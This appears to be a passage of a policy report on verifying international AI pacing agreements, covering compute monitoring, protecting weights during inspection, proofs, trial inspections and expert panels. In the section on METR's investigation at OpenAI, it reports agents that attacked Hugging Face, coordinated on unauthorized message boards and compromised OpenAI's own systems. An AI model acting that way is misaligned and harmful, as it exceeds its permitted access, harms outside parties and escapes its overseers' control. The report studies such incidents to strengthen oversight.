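Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about devices outside the chip, which they think engineers might design, build and deploy in as little as several months. They still expect full-scale verification to need at least a year of preparation.

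The cost of monitoring depends heavily on how precise it must be. A few standard electricity meters could cover a whole site, while measuring each chip separately might require changes to the servers. Baker and colleagues estimate that precise monitoring could take millions of sensors or taps worldwide, though one per rack would be enough if governments accepted larger errors.

If the security features of existing chips proved too weak, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. By comparison, Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for research on sealed monitoring devices in 2024, and another $2–10 million expected for related hardware research in 2025. Some of the long waiting times may therefore reflect low spending on this research.

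### Who knows what

The model developer knows how often chips must share results, what utilization is achievable and how much bandwidth customers need. Scher and Thiergart say that setting their bandwidth limit properly would require extensive engagement with developers. Without that help, a drafter might choose a limit that severely disrupts ordinary services or one that new training methods can get around. But if a developer exaggerated its needs and persuaded negotiators to raise the limit a hundredfold, the distributed training in the calculation above would become practical again.

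Many developers rent their computing from cloud providers, which know the sites better than the developers do. A provider knows how technicians wired the racks. It also knows which customer used which chips and for how long, because the industry bills by the chip-hour. OpenAI's GPT-4 Technical Report lists 287 contributors but credits Microsoft separately for infrastructure work. A drafter who consulted only OpenAI would have missed the people who ran the machines.

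That drafter might also make the developer alone responsible for declarations, although the developer can't see what other customers do in the same building. Baker and colleagues suggest that cloud providers could have a duty to report violations. If a provider should have noticed a violation but stayed silent, its silence would be evidence that it was involved.

Chip makers know how the chips communicate, how much power each operation takes and how well the security features work. Without their advice, a drafter could require a tap on every link between chips even where there is nowhere to attach one. Harack and colleagues note that new features on the chips might need the active participation of Nvidia and Huawei. But Nvidia would profit if governments decided to replace old chips, so negotiators should ask someone else whether external devices would be good enough instead.

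The companies that build data centers know about the power lines, backup generators, cooling and spare rooms. Without their plans, an inspector might put a meter on the grid connection and miss a generator behind the building. The International Atomic Energy Agency deals with a similar problem by checking the design of nuclear facilities, including during construction.

Google designs its own AI chips and operates its own data centers, so it could answer most of these questions by itself. That would be convenient for a drafter, but fewer outsiders could contradict its answers.

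A rule based on good advice can become outdated. Suppose negotiators learned that large training runs needed 100,000 chips in one place and decided to inspect only sites of that size. Once distributed training worked well enough, a state could use 20 sites with 5,000 chips each. Scher and Thiergart think a government would readily pay 30 percent more for such a run. Lowering the limit to sites above 5 megawatts would cover these sites at first, since each needs about 6. But the computing that chips deliver per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year, so after three years each site could do the same work with about 1.5 megawatts.

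A better rule would add up all the chips that one organization controls, wherever they are. Baker and colleagues define a cluster this way, and they would track chips from the factory onward so that chips split among small buildings would still be counted.

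## Protecting model weights and trade secrets during inspection

Meters, cameras and network taps could expose secrets that a developer has good reason to keep from foreign inspectors. Some of these secrets would be dangerous if they leaked, so an agreement has to protect them. But often only the developer can tell which information is sensitive, and overly broad protections would let the developer withhold evidence that inspectors need.

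### What could leak

A thief who copies the weights avoids the cost of training the model. Training methods take up less space than weights and are harder to guard. They include how a developer mixes its data, which tasks it uses for reinforcement learning and which experiments failed. An inspector with the right background could remember much of this after reading the logs for an afternoon.

The servers under inspection may handle customers' data, such as a hospital's patient records, which the developer usually has a contractual or legal duty to protect. Inspectors would also learn about the site's security, such as how staff get in and which machines hold the weights. A government could use that knowledge to plan a theft later.

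The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that even a site's location or computing capacity can reveal strategic information. A monitoring device left by inspectors might also contain a backdoor, so the Board wants several countries to audit the hardware and software.

### How quickly weights can leave a building

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8×10^12 bits. Dividing this by the speed of the connection gives the time needed to copy it:

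| Outgoing speed | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

Someone could steal the weights within minutes at the highest transfer speed, but at the lowest the theft would take three months, giving the security team time to notice. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to restrict the flow of data out of the systems that hold its weights.

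The bandwidth limit has to cover the whole site. The previous section's limit allowed one megabit per second for each pod of 128 chips. A site with 50,000 chips has about 390 pods, and a thief who could use all their connections together could copy the model weights in less than six hours. But a limit of one megabit per second for the whole site would leave room for the text output of only one busy pod. A developer with many customers would therefore have to filter its ordinary traffic and apply the strict limit to everything else, including the inspectors' connection.

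An agreement could set a fixed limit on how much data inspectors take out per visit. A limit of 100 megabytes would be plenty for written findings and measurements, but it is only a ten-thousandth of the size of a model with one terabyte of weights. The Scher draft's ban on carrying out storage devices is just as important, because a memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte.

Limiting connection speeds does not protect training methods, because two pages of notes describing them would take a fraction of a second to send over the slowest connection in the table. A developer can protect its methods only by controlling what inspectors see.

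### Who might steal them

In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, published *Securing AI Model Weights*. They defined five security levels according to the strongest attacker a developer could probably stop:

| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
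| 3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency, standard operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Most capable states, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Inspectors from a rival state could be working for the attackers that security levels 4 and 5 are meant to stop. Nevo and colleagues thought that level 5 security would take years to reach and would need help from national security agencies. A developer that says it can't protect its weights from such inspectors may well be right.

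However, a developer that can't stop a level 5 operation is at risk even without inspectors on site, so keeping them out removes only the extra risk that a visit creates. Negotiators should ask developers which attacks an inspection would make easier, because those are the ones inspection rules can address. If developers instead persuaded negotiators to wait for level 5 security, inspections might not start for years.

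### Managed access

Managed access lets a host hide sensitive things while showing inspectors what they need. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex, inspectors and the host negotiate the details of a challenge inspection on site, and the host must allow "the greatest degree of access" compatible with its constitutional duties on property and searches. The host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also have inspectors choose a random share of the buildings to inspect, and restrict chemical analysis to checking whether a listed substance is present.

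In a data center, the host could cover screens and labels while inspectors picked racks at random. A network monitor could show only whether traffic had exceeded the limit, just as the chemical test gives only a yes or no.

A host that refuses full access must make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' concern in another way, and it may not use the rules to hide a violation. These rules have been in force since 1997, but by 2025 no state had requested a challenge inspection. Drafters can borrow wording that states have already accepted, although they have little evidence of how it would work in a real dispute. Trial inspections could provide some of that evidence.

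### Fingerprints and proofs

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, lets inspectors recognize a file without keeping a copy:

1. The developer runs the weights through a public formula that produces a 32-byte number. Changing even one weight produces a completely different number, and nobody can work backward from the number to the weights.
2. The developer gives inspectors the number before they decide what to check.
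3. At a later test, software that both sides trust calculates the number again from the model on the machine. If the numbers match, the file hasn't changed.

The same method works for code. The developer should add a long random number to short files before fingerprinting them, or an inspector could guess the contents and check whether the fingerprint matched.

Fingerprints take little computation and are already in everyday use, but they can't show how a developer trained a model or whether that model is the one answering customers. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype for checking which model produced a response. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that a provider first commits to a particular model and can then prove that each response came from it. The proof is a zkSNARK, a cryptographic proof that can show someone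 did a calculation correctly without revealing its secret inputs.

Proving a response with FlashProve takes 70 to 95 times as much computing as producing an ordinary response, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. But inspectors could ask for proofs of only a random sample of responses, without telling the provider in advance which ones. Sampling one response in 10,000 would add less than 1 percent to the provider's computing.

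Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify pacing agreements. They would be most useful in safety tests, where a developer might otherwise substitute a weaker model. They wouldn't show what other chips at the site were doing, so a developer could answer every customer honestly while using those chips to train a forbidden model. Anthropic would be subject to such checks itself, so it matters that the code is open source and others can look for flaws.

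### Re-running part of a training run

To check a declared training run, inspectors can repeat small parts of it:

1. During training, the developer saves the state of the model at regular intervals. It gives inspectors a fingerprint of each saved copy and of the code and data used in between.
2. Inspectors choose some intervals at random after the run.
3. A data center that both sides trust loads the copy from the start of each chosen interval, repeats the training and compares the result with the next copy.

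The results may differ slightly because of rounding, so the parties have to agree on a tolerance. If the developer had faked 5 percent of the intervals, 60 random checks would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one fake (1 − 0.95^60).

Shorter intervals greatly reduce the computing these checks require. The 42-day run in the earlier example used 50.4 million chip-hours. If the developer split it into 1,000 intervals of about an hour, repeating 60 of them would take a trusted site with 1,000 chips 126 days. With 10,000 intervals of six minutes, repeating 60 would take about 13 days and be just as likely to catch a developer that had faked 5 percent of the intervals. If each saved copy took a terabyte, the 10,000 copies would need 10 petabytes of storage, which a company with 50,000 chips can afford.

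A successful re-run shows that the chips did the declared work, but it can't reveal a run on undeclared chips. It also requires the developer to hand over its weights, code and data, so their security depends on where the re-run happens. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

### Secure hardware and shared facilities

Confidential computing is a feature of recent AI chips that keeps data encrypted or isolated while the chip works on it. In the setup the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes, a developer supplies a private model and an evaluator supplies private test questions. Both can review the code that will run, and neither learns anything about the other's material except the final result.

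The Board doubts that this feature would hold up against every state. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD server processors with similar protection. The attack required physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment. The host always has physical access, so inspectors shouldn't rely on this feature alone.

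Existing sites could instead get sealed power meters and bandwidth monitors that report their readings and any attempt to tamper with them. These devices don't record the computation itself, so they protect secrets well but give inspectors less information. Future chips might prove any fact about a computation without revealing anything else. The most optimistic experts think hardware that rival states could trust would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to develop, while the most pessimistic think it's impossible. Because forecasts vary so widely, a treaty shouldn't depend on such hardware.

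Harack and colleagues propose the most ambitious option, a trusted data center that the parties could build and guard together. A developer would send it an encrypted model, the facility would run an agreed test or repeat part of a training run, and only the result would leave. Both sides would have to trust the chips, but Chinese and American delegations might each suspect chips from the other's country. The facility would also be an especially attractive target for spies if it held models from several developers at once. Erasing each model after its test would reduce that risk.

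### Need and convenience

Developers can explain better than anyone which details would help a competitor copy a model. They also have facts they would prefer to keep quiet, such as a failed safety test or a security lapse. The wording of the confidentiality clause determines what they can withhold.

Suppose one draft protects "commercially sensitive information", while another protects only weights, source code, training data, customer content and security plans. Under the first draft, Northgate, the invented incumbent from earlier, could refuse to say how many chip-hours it spent on research, arguing truthfully that competitors would learn something about its plans. Under the second, it would have to disclose that figure, which might be the main evidence of whether it was complying with a pacing agreement.

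A list will miss some real secrets, so developers should be able to add to it. They should have to explain how someone could use each item they add.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The evaluation group METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more access than it expected and kept sole control of its methods and conclusions, but that Anthropic could decline individual requests.

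Anthropic could also redact any non-public information from the report. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could share their main conclusions but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative.

METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Bot Mutiny reports that the evidence METR couldn't describe publicly included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

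Treaty drafters need some of this information. Frontier developers' internal data could narrow the wide range of estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks would help drafters judge how soon a speed limit might be needed. One of METR's central conclusions, as listed in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is that no observed bottleneck would prevent further acceleration, but outsiders largely have to trust METR on this.

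Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish conceded that they would make METR's work harder for outsiders to check, but said the details had commercial value and might help rivals speed up, as Brinsa reports from an Associated Press story. The safety argument is serious, because anyone who wants AI development to slow down has reason to worry about one company's shortcuts spreading to the rest. But the safety argument coincides with Anthropic's commercial interest, so an outsider can't tell which reason lay behind a particular redaction.

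On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full report. The company had a week to supply it or justify each redaction, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026). Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4. White repeated one general reason for all the redactions and accepted that they make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026).

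Byrne (2026) replied the same day that material can be shown to a committee in confidence even when there is a case for not publishing it, and gave Anthropic until December 11. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne has the better argument about confidential disclosure. White objects that other developers might learn from the material, but they wouldn't if the committee kept it secret. Committees sometimes leak, though, and this one would probably need outside experts to interpret estimates of algorithmic progress.

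Anthropic's earlier risk report, from August, shows what a public version can leave out. The public version described AI's speed-up of the company's research as significant but less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described an overall figure above two as plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models at the time were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

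A sentence saying that the speed-up might exceed a factor of two would probably not help a competitor build a better model. But it was important for judging whether Anthropic had complied with its own policy, and the public learned of it only after METR had read the private version. Anthropic deserves some credit for giving METR that version and for not using its redaction rights to keep the discrepancy out of METR's review.

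Anthropic also dropped a planned check midway through METR's work. METR was going to examine how the company divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but had not reached a conclusion when the check ended, Bot Mutiny reports. Anthropic had proposed in September that developers publish such figures regularly. Dropping a check is worse for verification than redacting its result, because it leaves even the outside evaluator without an answer.

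Other assessments have needed much less secrecy. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered misalignment risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. No redacted information was important to its conclusions except where METR noted it. A company can probably discuss how it supervises its agents without revealing how it trains them, but explaining why its research is accelerating comes close to revealing its methods. Negotiators should therefore expect a speed limit to cause more disputes about secrecy than safety testing would.

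### Settling disputed claims

Suppose inspectors find that Northgate has used 10 million chip-hours that its declared work doesn't explain. With the chips in the earlier example, this is enough for a training run of 1.4×10^25 FLOP. Northgate says it used the time for small experiments with a new training method, and that showing inspectors the logs would reveal the method.

A neutral arbiter could read the logs and tell the inspectors only whether Northgate's explanation is true. METR did something similar in March, when it reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's sabotage risk report and commented on the redactions (METR, 2026). METR had also seen five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version of a February report on automated research, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. But METR couldn't overrule Anthropic, and it has acknowledged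 that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

A treaty arbiter would need guaranteed access and the power to order disclosure. It would also have to be acceptable to both the United States and China and know enough to recognize a new training method. Many people with that knowledge have worked for a developer. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for a commission on confidentiality disputes, but it deals with leaks and is little help against a host that claims too much secrecy.

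Time limits can be simpler. Northgate might have to release the logs after a year, by which time competitors would probably have found the method or a better one. Companies also change their minds about what they can publish. Less than a month after METR's report appeared, Anthropic released training-loss data and capability scores for some of its unreleased models, though that material may not overlap with what it had redacted.

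But if Northgate had trained a forbidden model, it could use the model throughout a year's delay. Expiry dates are therefore better for building a public record than for stopping a violation. Inspectors also need a short deadline for settling the dispute itself. In a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host must let the team inside the site's perimeter within 108 hours of its arrival in the country. An operator could delete many logs in that time, so inspectors should routinely collect fingerprints of the logs before any dispute starts.

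The most promising rule would require Northgate to prove its claim another way. A trusted facility could rerun random samples of the disputed jobs and report only whether the jobs were small experiments or parts of one large run. Similarly, in the British dispute, the UK's AI Security Institute, which already works with Anthropic, could examine the redacted evidence and tell Byrne's committee whether it supports METR's conclusions.

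A host could still offer a useless substitute and call it a reasonable effort. To prevent this, drafters could ask developers to help list acceptable substitutes for each kind of evidence, and the arbiter could settle disagreements. If Northgate provided nothing adequate before the deadline, all the unexplained chip-hours could count as one training run under the agreement. Northgate could then keep its method secret, but 1.4×10^25 FLOP would count against its limit.

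## Hosting trial inspections

Most of the inspection methods described so far are still designs or small experiments. Governments could hold trial inspections before the rules are final to find out whether these methods work and what they cost. A developer or cloud provider would have to agree to host them. The best precedent comes from the chemical industry, which opened its plants to practice inspections while governments were still negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention.

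### Practice inspections at chemical plants

The chemical weapons negotiators had a problem much like the one with AI chips. Many ordinary plants could quickly switch to making weapons, and some of the ingredients were also used in peaceful products such as pesticides. The negotiators also didn't know how large an inspectorate they would need. Canada's *Systems study international verification organisation* (1987) called this very hard to estimate without trial inspections at existing plants.

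The Soviet Union formally proposed a broad program of trials in February 1988, and negotiators at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva wrote guidelines for them that year. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer 1990) lists reports from 18 countries by the end of 1989, including the United States, the Soviet Union, both German states, Brazil and Japan. India said it had also held a trial, and Conference papers include a report from Egypt, so at least 20 countries took part. The papers also include a second French trial. Conference records show that Australia submitted another report in February 1992, the last year of the talks.

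In these national trials, each government inspected plants on its own territory. In early 1989, for example, officials from the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency spent three days at an Akzo chemical plant in Gallipolis Ferry, West Virginia (Lewis, 1989, *Procedures Tested for a Chemical Arms Ban*). Governments wanted to test their methods and to get companies used to regular inspections.

Most of the trials took place at plants that made or used chemicals in the middle of three risk categories. The trials showed that inspectors might struggle to decide what counted as "the facility" when a plant made several products with the same equipment. Auditing a company's records might reduce the need to take chemical samples. The negotiators also learned that they had to work out how to settle disputes during a visit and how to evaluate the findings. The inspectors' instruments, they found, were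 not fully developed.

An AI trial would probably run into similar difficulties. Like a multi-purpose plant, a data center might train a model one week and serve customers the next. Inspectors would also have to decide how much to rely on job logs instead of re-running the work.

Britain also practiced challenge inspections at military sites, including ammunition facilities. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, records the lessons that a British official drew from such trials. The host could offer some form of access to every building, however sensitive. But when a host seemed too helpful, the inspectors became suspicious and felt that it was leading them. Tucker warns that trial challenge inspections in several countries all used teams of roughly ten people, while a large site could need many more. The fictional case at Tucker's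 workshop required 30, so a successful trial with ten would provide little evidence about the logistics of a real inspection.

The trials' effect on the treaty is harder to establish. At the end of 1989, the draft had no routine inspections for plants that made only the least dangerous listed chemicals, or no listed chemicals at all. West Germany proposed short, random checks to close this gap, tried them out in June 1989, and reported that inspectors could finish within a few hours. The final Convention provides for routine inspections at plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals. The trial may have helped bring this about, but Australia and Britain had also proposed extra checks, and West Germany had a reason to find that its own idea worked.

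The final text also covers two other matters that the trials examined. States can negotiate an agreement on how inspectors will work at a particular plant, and a host can offer alternatives to full access, as Britain had done in its tests. The draft already contained early versions of both provisions, so the trials probably refined them rather than inspiring them. Greco (1991), in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, thought the trials had produced a great deal of useful information for improving the treaty and expected the chemical industry's involvement to help build support for the treaty in each country.

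Trials can still be useful after negotiations end. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), written for the US Congress after the treaty had opened for signature, suggested that the government hold mock inspections at commercial plants to test ways of protecting trade secrets.

A national trial doesn't test the hardest condition, distrust between the inspectors and the host. The chemical weapons negotiators had begun to deal with this too. East Germany offered to hold a reciprocal trial with West Germany. In 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange data and carry out verification experiments, which they later completed, according to the US summary *Chemical Weapons Convention*. Their scientists also measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in 1988, two years before the Threshold Test Ban Treaty entered into force.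 AI negotiators could likewise start with national trials and then hold joint ones.

### An AI trial from start to finish

A trial should check a specific claim, because different claims need different equipment. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, gives three examples of such claims: that certain chips only run inference, that a company is serving a particular model that has passed agreed tests, and that a training run is using agreed code and data.

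Suppose Northgate, the invented incumbent, offers a data center with 1,200 racks of 32 chips each. It says that 1,000 of the racks only run inference and the other 200 train models. A one-week trial could go like this:

1. **Declaration.** Northgate gives an independent referee a list of every rack, its chips and the jobs it has run in the past month. It also hands over fingerprints of the logs.
2. **Inspectors.** The organizers choose ten people with no stake in Northgate. The team includes network and power engineers, an auditor and somebody who has trained large models.
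3. **Planted discrepancies.** The referee alters the inspectors' copy of the declaration by relabeling some of the training racks as inference racks. Northgate's staff don't know which entries are false, so they can't steer the inspectors toward them or away from them. The inspectors don't know how many there are, and in some trials there should be none.
4. **Measurements.** The inspectors pick racks at random, count the chips and compare power use and network traffic with the declared jobs. They then ask for re-runs of a few jobs.
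5. **Costs.** Both sides record staff time, lost chip-hours and any interruption to customers.
6. **Report.** The referee reveals the false entries. The organizers publish how many the inspectors caught, how many they missed and how many honest racks they wrongly accused.

If no discrepancies were planted and the inspectors found nothing, no one could tell whether Northgate was honest or the inspectors were incompetent. Finland organized similar tests of laboratories during the chemical weapons talks. Scientists added warfare agents or their decay products to some samples and harmless decoys to others. The laboratories detected all the agents but raised a few false alarms.

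The cost depends heavily on the procedure. If inspectors took 60 racks out of service for four hours each, Northgate would lose 7,680 chip-hours, worth about $15,000 at the earlier price of $2 per chip-hour. Ten inspectors and ten escorts working for five days would cost another $100,000, assuming $1,000 per person per day. But if the inspectors needed the whole site to stop for a day to get clean power readings, Northgate would lose $1.8 million of computing. Negotiators could use such figures to judge a developer's complaint that inspections are too expensive.

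Northgate should be able to correct errors in the report and remove real secrets, but not to remove a failed check or decide, after seeing the results, whether the report appears. Everyone has to agree on these terms before the trial starts, when nobody knows who the results will embarrass.

### Who chooses the racks

Suppose 5 percent of the racks Northgate declares as inference racks are secretly training a model. As with the faked training intervals discussed earlier, a random sample of 60 racks has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one that is training. If Northgate chooses the 60 racks, it can leave out all the ones that are training.

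Letting Northgate exclude a few racks would be almost as bad. If it could declare 50 of the 1,000 racks too sensitive to inspect, it could put the whole hidden training run on those 50. Inspectors could then choose freely among the other 950 and find nothing. Any rack Northgate excludes therefore needs a substitute check, such as a sealed power and network monitor.

| How the inspectors get their 60 racks | Chance of catching the cheating |
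|---|---|
| At random, 5% misdeclared | About 95% |
| At random, 5% misdeclared, but inspectors recognize only half of those they see | About 78% |
| At random, 1% misdeclared | About 45% |
| At random, after the host excludes 5% of racks | Possibly zero |
| The host chooses | Possibly zero |

The second row shows why a trial is useful. Only a test with planted discrepancies can show how often inspectors recognize a misdeclared rack, whereas the odds of picking one can be calculated without a trial. The referee could also draw the random sample in advance and make sure it contains enough false entries to measure the recognition rate.

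Inspections are harder to time in a data center than in a chemical plant. When Britain dismantled an old nerve-agent facility, traces of sarin remained after about twenty years and two rounds of steam cleaning. Software can move a job to another rack in minutes and leave no trace on the chips. Inspectors would therefore have to compare the racks they chose with traffic and power records made before Northgate learned of their choice.

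### Pilots and outside evaluators in 2026

Engineers are already testing some of the equipment. Amodo is building a pilot system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The system records network traffic and recomputes the work to check it. Amodo is also working on power analysis and on ways to wipe a chip's memory. The company says it needs companies and governments to tell it which claims matter most, since some tools can check only one claim.

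Lucid Computing, a startup, has put monitoring equipment on racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded red team, whose job is to defeat the monitoring, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures. This arrangement is close to what a trial inspection needs. But a research cluster has no paying customers to disrupt and few commercial secrets to protect, so the test can't show how a company like Northgate would behave as a host.

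Governments have more experience with testing models. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart test some models before release. In late 2024, they jointly tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and published their findings. Such tests show what the model supplied by the developer can do, but the testers don't count chips or check whether the company has trained another model it hasn't mentioned. The two governments are also allies, which makes them much more likely to accept each other's findings than the United States and China are.

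Under the September plan, Anthropic's embedded evaluators would work further inside the company, with offices, access badges and company laptops, ABC News reported. Amodei gave METR as an example of a suitable team and compared the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. According to Amodei, the evaluators had started work by November.

METR's assessment of the pace of Anthropic's research shows some of what a long stay by evaluators can produce, including disputes about redactions. OpenAI has promised a similar program. To judge either program, outsiders need to know who the evaluators are, what they can see and what they may publish without permission.

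A bank can't dismiss its supervisors, but Anthropic made its commitment voluntarily and can withdraw it. A Chinese negotiator would also have little reason to trust American evaluators invited by an American company. Embedded evaluators could still help a treaty inspectorate by learning what normal operations look like and which records are reliable.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

METR's work at OpenAI in the summer shows how much an outside investigation depends on who selects the evidence. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) answers seven questions that METR and OpenAI had agreed on. At OpenAI's request, one of these was whether the test the agents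 were taking had contributed to their behavior.

OpenAI also set the investigation period, June 26 to July 13. That period excluded the agents' use of unauthorized message boards during training since May and their compromise of OpenAI's own systems after July 13. METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its plans to prevent another attack either.

On the first two visits, the evaluators had about 285 transcripts (records of what an agent did and how it reasoned), which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that the set might be incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which it had already shared. It had found this larger set with a simple search for agents that had interacted with the main message board.

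The larger set changed the evaluators' understanding of the attack. For example, they had thought that "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project, but on the third visit they learned that it was usually the name of an agent that had organized much of the work. They also checked whether the set was complete by picking 100 messages at random and trying to trace each to a transcript. They concluded that the set covered the agents responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. An inspector could use the same method to test a host's records, although in this case the messages had also come from OpenAI.

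The evaluators interviewed nine researchers in some depth, but they couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves or run the main model involved. OpenAI said it had locked its own researchers out of that model too. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had previously said that a thorough investigation would need, among other things, to run all the models involved and search the training data for similar incidents. By that standard, the evaluators reconstructed one attack well but didn't explain how training had produced the behavior.

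There were more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many for three people to read, so the team had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol analyze them, using about $400,000 worth of free access. METR warns that the model made errors the team took some time to notice, and probably others the team never caught. A treaty inspectorate would also have too many logs to read. It would need its own tools, because it couldn't rely on a host's model to find the host's violations.

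METR also admits that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions and credits OpenAI with sharing much more than originally planned. Still, an evaluator that needs another invitation has a reason to soften its criticism. Giving inspectors a legal right to return would weaken that incentive.

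| Current arrangement | What outsiders examine | What a treaty inspection would add |
|---|---|---|
| Amodo and Lucid pilots | Test racks | A commercial site with real secrets and customers |
| US and UK pre-release tests | A model that the developer supplies | Checks on chips and undeclared training |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Safety practices, incidents and training processes | A right of entry that the company can't withdraw |
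| METR at OpenAI | Records of one incident | Inspectors' own choice of questions, dates and data |

### What a host gains

Hosting a trial would give Northgate early influence over the procedure. Its engineers could show inspectors that a proposed measurement doesn't work, or suggest one that causes less disruption. They would also get practice before real inspections began. Northgate could also tell customers and governments that it had let inspectors in, and that would be a fair claim to credit if it had agreed in advance to let the organizers publish a failure.

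The procedure could end up tailored to Northgate's own sites. Northgate owns its buildings, uses the same kind of chip throughout and has software that logs every job. A procedure based on those logs might take its staff a few hours. Openfield, its smaller rival, may rent a changing mix of chips from several cloud providers, each with its own log format, so the same procedure could take it much longer.

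This could happen without bad intent, since inspectors naturally write procedures that work at the site in front of them. The chemical trials mostly avoided this problem by using many plants in many countries, including the multi-purpose plants that caused the most difficulty. METR's study of four developers in early 2026 is a modest precedent for AI. METR reports that each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. But all four are large American companies, so a procedure that suited them all might still not suit Openfield or a Chinese developer.

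Northgate might also learn how to cheat. If the report described which false entries the inspectors missed, Northgate would know what kind of training job could pass as inference. The organizers should publish the number of misses and share the details only with the inspectors, who need them to improve their methods.

Governments could reduce both risks by paying for the trials, so that smaller companies could afford to host them, and by repeating each procedure at a different kind of site before adopting it. After Northgate, a cloud provider with many tenants could host the next trial, followed by Openfield. If a check took Northgate's engineers four hours but Openfield's engineers two weeks, negotiators should change it before putting it in a treaty.

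## Serving on technical panels and writing standards

Someone has to turn the results of trial inspections into treaty wording and revise that wording as the technology changes. Governments usually give this work to a technical panel, whose experts advise the treaty's members but don't vote on the rules. Companies have an obvious claim to seats because they employ many of the people who understand the subject. Industry employees have held such seats for more than three decades under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out ozone-depleting chemicals.

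### What a panel does for a treaty

A panel's first job is to assess the evidence before governments start bargaining. According to the UN Environment Programme's *TEAP Primer*, the Montreal Protocol's members must review its controls at least every four years, using reports from expert panels. Governments also ask the panels specific questions. In 2022, for instance, they approved a study by the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) of how much money the treaty's fund would need for 2024–2026. According to IISD, an environmental policy institute, this let the panel begin preparatory work for the funding talks.

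Once drafting begins, a panel can show negotiators what a phrase would cover. In the earlier example, the same model fell above or below a limit of 10^26 FLOP depending on what "training compute" included, and a panel could point this out before anyone signed.

After the treaty enters into force, the panel's reports help governments keep the technical annexes up to date. Under the Montreal Protocol, members can tighten the schedule for a chemical the treaty already controls by a qualified two-thirds vote if consensus fails, and the change binds everyone without new ratification. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which each country has to ratify. An AI treaty could put its compute threshold under the quicker procedure, but it would need reports much more often than every four years. If the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold a year, it would fall about 1,300-fold in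 four years.

TEAP only advises. UNEP's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* bars it from recommending policy or judging national plans. Technical advice would be harder to separate from policy for AI, since deciding whether to count discarded attempts is a technical question that also determines who has to obey the rule.

### Industry experts inside the Montreal Protocol

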